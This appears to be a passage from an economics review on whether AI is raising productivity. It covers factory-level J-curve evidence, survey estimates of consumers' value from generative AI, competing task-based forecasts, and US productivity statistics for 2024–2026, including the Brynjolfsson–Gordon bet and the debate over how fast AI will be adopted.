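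| Comparison | Change in productivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, allowing for size, equipment, management and other technology | −1.33% | Plants may differ in ways the data don't record |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% | Something else may have changed at the firms that adopted AI |
| Plants in 2021 whose managers did or did not report a lack of AI expertise | About −44% | Applies to few plants and rests on a strong assumption |

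McElheran and colleagues derived the 44% estimate by comparing plants that reported a lack of AI expertise with plants that did not, which used more AI. They divided the productivity gap between the two groups by the gap in AI use, assuming that expertise affected productivity only through AI use. But AI use differed by only about 8%, so the division magnifies any other difference between the groups more than tenfold. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate describes only the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI because they had the skills, many of which had little digital information for the systems to learn from. McElheran and colleagues warn against treating the figure as typical, and the estimates of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the average plant.

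By 2021, firms that had used AI in 2017 and were still in business had increased their sales, employment and labor productivity faster than other manufacturers. This comparison overstates the gains because it leaves out firms that adopted AI and went out of business. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains made up for the earlier losses. They reported "causal evidence" of a J-curve in an earlier 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but in the December 2025 draft they more cautiously describe the findings as consistent with one.

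Productivity fell most at older plants. Many had relied on routines in which ordinary workers knew the production targets and regularly reviewed the results, and these plants tended to drop such routines when they adopted AI. The economists estimate that dropping them accounts for about half of the productivity loss at plants at least 25 years old. Young firms and firms trying to grow by entering new markets did better.

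McElheran and colleagues argue that the dip was at least partly real, and not just a failure of the statistics to count the capital that plants were building. Half-finished goods piled up, profits fell in some of the estimates, and plants bought robots and shed workers. Falling profits alone wouldn't prove the dip was real, because spending on training also lowers profits while building something of value. The routines that older plants abandoned are stronger evidence. In the J-curve formula, hidden capital grows while measured productivity sags, but these plants were losing hidden capital they already had, so their dip looks more like lost output than unmeasured investment.

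The study is the best direct support so far for the lag explanation, since it shows losses followed by growth in the same industries. It gives less support to the J-curve as an account of measurement error, because if the dip is mostly real, correcting the statistics for hidden investment will not remove it.

### What AI is worth to the people who use it

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so GDP leaves out most of the value they get from them. To estimate that value, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a single amount, chosen at random for each person, between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

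In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's update, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while value per user fell slightly.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the March total would be $16 billion. An average is the right basis for a total, but this one depends on how people at the top of the range answer a hypothetical question, and people often name different sums when no money changes hands. The totals could be too low, because some 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation counts none of the value above that amount. They could also overstate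 the benefit missing from GDP. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and part of what they value is probably time saved on the job. If that time produces more output, GDP already includes some of the benefit.

The productivity paradox concerns growth, so the relevant figure is the increase in uncounted value, which was $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or roughly 0.2% of US national output. That is large enough to give the mismeasurement explanation some support that it lacked in 2017, when hardly anyone used AI directly. But this uncounted value cannot explain the slowdown that began around 2005, long before generative AI was widely used.

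### Concentration without clear evidence of waste

The redistribution explanation requires both concentrated gains and waste, and there is some evidence of concentration. In Britain, where the executive survey is most detailed, larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI. The larger and better-paying ones also expected bigger productivity gains from it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, while smaller ones expected to add a few jobs.

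But firms that use AI more don't necessarily gain more from it, and the factory evidence is mixed. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that larger plants were more likely to use AI in 2021, but previously productive plants were not. The heavy losses at old plants could help newcomers catch up with established firms. Big companies, however, have an advantage over single-plant firms. According to McElheran and colleagues, when one of a company's plants used AI, its other plants also became more productive, although the size of this effect (about 40%) comes from the same fragile method as the 44% loss.

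Evidence of waste is much harder to find. The extra code in Chen and Stratton's data was stuck in a queue inside the firm and took no customers from other firms, so it is not waste of this kind. The consumer surveys also fit poorly with the idea that AI companies keep the gains. The companies' estimated revenue from consumers worldwide was about $14 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of what American users alone said the tools were worth to them beyond what they paid. Redistribution may well describe which firms pull ahead, but without a measurement of the waste, it does not explain weak aggregate productivity.

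## The US productivity statistics and the dispute over AI's effect, 2024 to 2026

Studies of call centers, software firms and factories measure AI's effect one workplace at a time. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used results of this kind to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon did the same. Both forecasts used the same formula, but their central estimates differed by a factor of ten.

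### Two forecasts from one formula

The formula is

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × saving in labor costs on those tasks × labor's share of costs.

It rests on Hulten's theorem. When a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. Suppose icing cakes takes up 5% of the bakery's work, a machine cuts the labor needed for icing by 20%, and labor makes up two-thirds of costs. The bakery's total costs then fall by 5% × 20% × 2/3, or about 0.7%.

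Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, split the share of tasks affected into two parts. One is the share of tasks that AI could do or help with, and the other is how many of those firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. The last column uses round values that reproduce Aghion and Bunel's median forecast:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel (median) |
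|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Extra TFP growth per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Aghion and Bunel's estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so Acemoglu's forecast is at the bottom of that range. Most of the difference comes from the first two rows. Counting 60% of tasks as exposed triples the result, and using the higher share of profitable tasks then doubles it.

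The evidence for these inputs was thin. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results, a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in an early version of the call-center study. His 23% figure for profitable tasks came from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it can automate anything. That figure looks too low, because chatbots need much less setup and AI has become cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. Acemoglu's result is still closer to what firms have experienced so far, since executives in the four-country survey reported gains of only about 0.1% a year.

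Acemoglu's forecast is a mild form of the false-hopes explanation, in which AI works but adds too little to be noticeable in the national figures. He expected a gain for the whole economy about a quarter the size of the one Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson projected in 2017 from self-driving vehicles and call centers alone, although they projected labor productivity, a different measure. He also warned that some new uses of AI, such as manipulating people online, could add to GDP while making people worse off, which is similar to the waste in the redistribution explanation.

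Aghion and Bunel's forecast resembles the lag explanation, but with a short lag. They supported it by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the US digital boom around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in the 1920s. Like all such comparisons, this assumes that AI will raise productivity as successful technologies did in the past.

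The formula covers only doing existing tasks more cheaply, and leaves out new products and faster scientific research. That omission matters more now than in 2024 because, as Carollo and colleagues note, AI is already speeding up research. Their examples include protein research with the AI system AlphaFold and what they call the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. But a discovery raises productivity only once someone turns it into a product or a better process, which may take more than ten years. The formula also gives a ten-year total without yearly figures, so a few weak early years would contradict neither forecast.

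### The "harvest phase"

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the payoff from AI had begun. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase" (reported in Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

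The government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had added 1.46 million in 2024. At the same time, forecasters' running estimate for fourth-quarter GDP growth was an annual rate of 3.7%. If output was growing that fast with hardly any additional workers, output per hour had to be rising quickly.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, updated Solow's remark that same weekend: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He said a J-curve might or might not explain this.

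Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics disagreed with Slok. Output in the information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and Brown concluded that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity growth. But these industries also produce AI, so their output can rise sharply when customers buy more computing and AI services, whether or not those customers become more productive.

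The 3.7% figure proved too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official productivity data, first estimated fourth-quarter output growth at 2.6% for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. By late March it had cut that estimate to 1.5%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Over the same weeks, its estimate of productivity growth for the whole of 2025 fell from 2.2% to 2.1%. After a broader revision in November, the estimate is 2.3%, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

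One weak quarter cannot explain the whole difference between 2.7% and 2.3% if both are yearly averages. Lowering a quarter's annualized growth by two points reduces output in that quarter by about 0.5%, but reduces average output for the year by only about 0.125%. The quarter matters four times as much in a comparison of the end of 2025 with the end of 2024. The Bureau first estimated that end-to-end growth at 2.8%, then at 2.5% in March, so Brynjolfsson's number was a reasonable reading of provisional data.

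The timing is a bigger problem for the harvest claim than the size of the revision:

| Year | Growth in output per hour | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.8% |

Productivity growth in 2025 was well above the average of the previous decade, but it was slower than in 2024 on both measures, even though far more people were using AI. The TFP figures date from March 2026, before the Bureau raised its estimate of 2025 output growth by 0.2 points. If the other inputs stay the same, TFP growth for 2025 will be nearer 1%, which is still a slowdown. Brynjolfsson had cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

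### The figures for 2026

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Output grew 3.7% and hours worked 0.1%, the same combination Brynjolfsson had noticed in February.

An annual rate of 3.6% means that output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. Annualizing also multiplies any errors by four, so if statisticians overestimate output by a quarter of a percent, growth looks one percentage point faster. The Bureau has already raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%, and in June it put first-quarter growth at 0.3%. It will publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8, 2026. Growth over the last four quarters is a better guide. It was 2.1%, slightly lower than in 2025.

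Productivity growth has recovered to 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947. In 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson ran a regression that forecast growth of 2.1% a year for the decade after the slump, simply because growth tends to return to its average. The recovery so far is close to that forecast, which took no account of AI.

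### How data centers can raise output per hour

As with the bakery's new ovens, labor productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Growth in output per hour is roughly the sum of three parts:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills.

Suppose equipment makes up 90% of a data-center company's costs. If the company installs 50% more servers, keeps the same staff and sells 45% more computing, its output per hour rises by 45%. Its total factor productivity (TFP) does not change, because the additional servers account for all of that growth (90% × 50% = 45%). A country that builds enough data centers can therefore report faster labor productivity growth even if none of the businesses renting the computers have found a better way to work.

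US labor productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Capital of all kinds contributed 0.9 percentage points of that growth, total factor productivity (TFP) 0.8 and changes in the workforce 0.4, which don't sum exactly because of rounding. More than half of the growth therefore came from capital and workforce changes rather than better methods or technology.

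AI does not account for all of the capital contribution, however. Capital had contributed more in 2024, at 1.1 points. In the detailed figures, which end in 2024, computers and other information equipment accounted for only 0.3 points of the 2.7% growth in capital, and their contribution had shrunk for two years in a row. Since capital makes up roughly 40% of costs in the Bureau's figures, this equipment added only about 0.1 points to output growth. Carollo and colleagues describe a steep rise in data-center investment, so its effect may be larger in 2025 and 2026, but data centers cannot explain the strong growth of 2024.

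The industry figures for 2025, which the Bureau published on November 20, 2026, give little support for broad productivity gains from AI. TFP rose in only seven of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to a summary by Targeted News Service. A general purpose technology whose benefits had begun to spread across the economy should eventually raise TFP in most industries. But one year of industry data is noisy, and a few industries also accounted for much of the computer boom in the late 1990s.

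### Rival explanations for the recovery

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fits that timing, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows TFP growth of 3.9% in 2021 and −1.1% in 2022. The official series does not adjust for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, so this swing probably owes more to the pandemic and the reopening than to technology. The two-year average of 1.4% was still well above the 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019.

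This timing rules out generative AI as the cause of the recovery's start, but AI may have helped sustain it. Other causes may have faded while AI's contribution grew, and aggregate data cannot separate their effects. The Federal Reserve economists consider AI a general purpose technology that will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and they think growth may rise further as firms learn to use it. They disagree with Brynjolfsson mainly about whether the wait for these gains is over.

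The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that a verification bottleneck may be limiting AI's effect on productivity. AI can produce a contract, a diagnosis or a piece of software in minutes, but someone still has to check it, and checking can take up much of the time saved. The clearest example is the queues for code review that Chen and Stratton found. The bottleneck is one more implementation lag if firms find faster ways to check AI's work, but if they can't, it permanently limits what AI can add, and the false-hopes explanation becomes more plausible.

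The J-curve cannot support both the claim that the harvest has begun and the claim that the statistics understate current productivity growth. Measured TFP growth is too high during the harvest phase, so if that phase began in 2025, true growth was below the measured 0.8%. If firms were instead still mostly building hidden capital, true growth was above 0.8%, but the harvest had not begun.

Heavy spending on AI does not show which phase of the productivity J-curve the economy is in. Measured growth can overstate true growth even while hidden investment is rising, as it does in the middle periods of the hypothetical economy that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to illustrate the curve. This happens only when the existing stock of hidden capital is large relative to the increase in new investment. Most firms use AI lightly, so they probably have not built such a stock, and no one has published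 an estimate of it.

There are also hints of the other two explanations, mismeasurement and redistribution, in the data. Software prices have risen, which Carollo and colleagues suggest may partly reflect new AI features. If price indexes treat that part as inflation, real output leaves out some of AI's benefit. The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0% over the year, about half as much as productivity. This fits the part of the redistribution explanation in which a few people capture the gains. However, the labor share does not measure the waste that the explanation also predicts, and output per hour is growing at its long-run average.

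### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon that output per hour in private nonfarm businesses will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

Brynjolfsson is ahead, with growth of 2.2% a year through the third quarter of 2026. The ten-year average would fall to 1.8% only if growth slowed to about 1% a year for the remaining three and a quarter years, which would be slower than in the years after the financial crisis.

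If Brynjolfsson won the bet, it would show that Gordon was too pessimistic about productivity, but not that Brynjolfsson was right about AI, because much of his lead comes from the years before firms used generative AI widely. A bet on when growth would exceed the postwar average, or on which firms would account for it, would have tested the lag explanation more directly.

### Whether AI agents will shorten the lag

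People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and people who expect it to take decades both cite implementation lags. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will take decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how fast organizations, laws and habits change. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, because people need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

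Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that generative AI has spread as fast as its number of users suggests. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, as do firms in the executive survey that use AI only lightly. They consider electricity the better guide, since improving the generators could not have reorganized the factories.

The writer and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel disputes this use of history. In a December 2025 essay on AI progress, he argues that AI able to work like a human employee would spread much faster than earlier technologies. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. Companies already hire people, even though each new employee is a risk and takes months to train, so they should find such an AI easier to take on. On this view, adoption has been slow mostly because the models of 2025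 could not yet do the job. Patel's view of those models is therefore close to the false-hopes explanation, but he expects a very short lag for their successors.

His argument is strongest where the complementary investment is office work. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can connect old software systems, write instructions and train staff, which are some of the largest costs of installing new business software. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson described a small group of "power users" who were already automating whole processes with agents and finishing weeks of work in hours. Each generation of agents can also take on longer tasks.

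Patel's argument is weaker where the delay comes from permits, legal liability or physical construction. Waymo's cars could drive themselves years before they reached 14 cities, and more capable software would not have built the cars. Coding is the most favorable case for Patel, since the product is digital and agents can help with the checking, yet firms in Chen and Stratton's data still had longer reviews. Those firms also offer the best test of his argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the gains from computers were still growing seven years after firms bought them, so if agents shorten the lag, firms that adopted them in 2025 should see most of their gains well before 2032.
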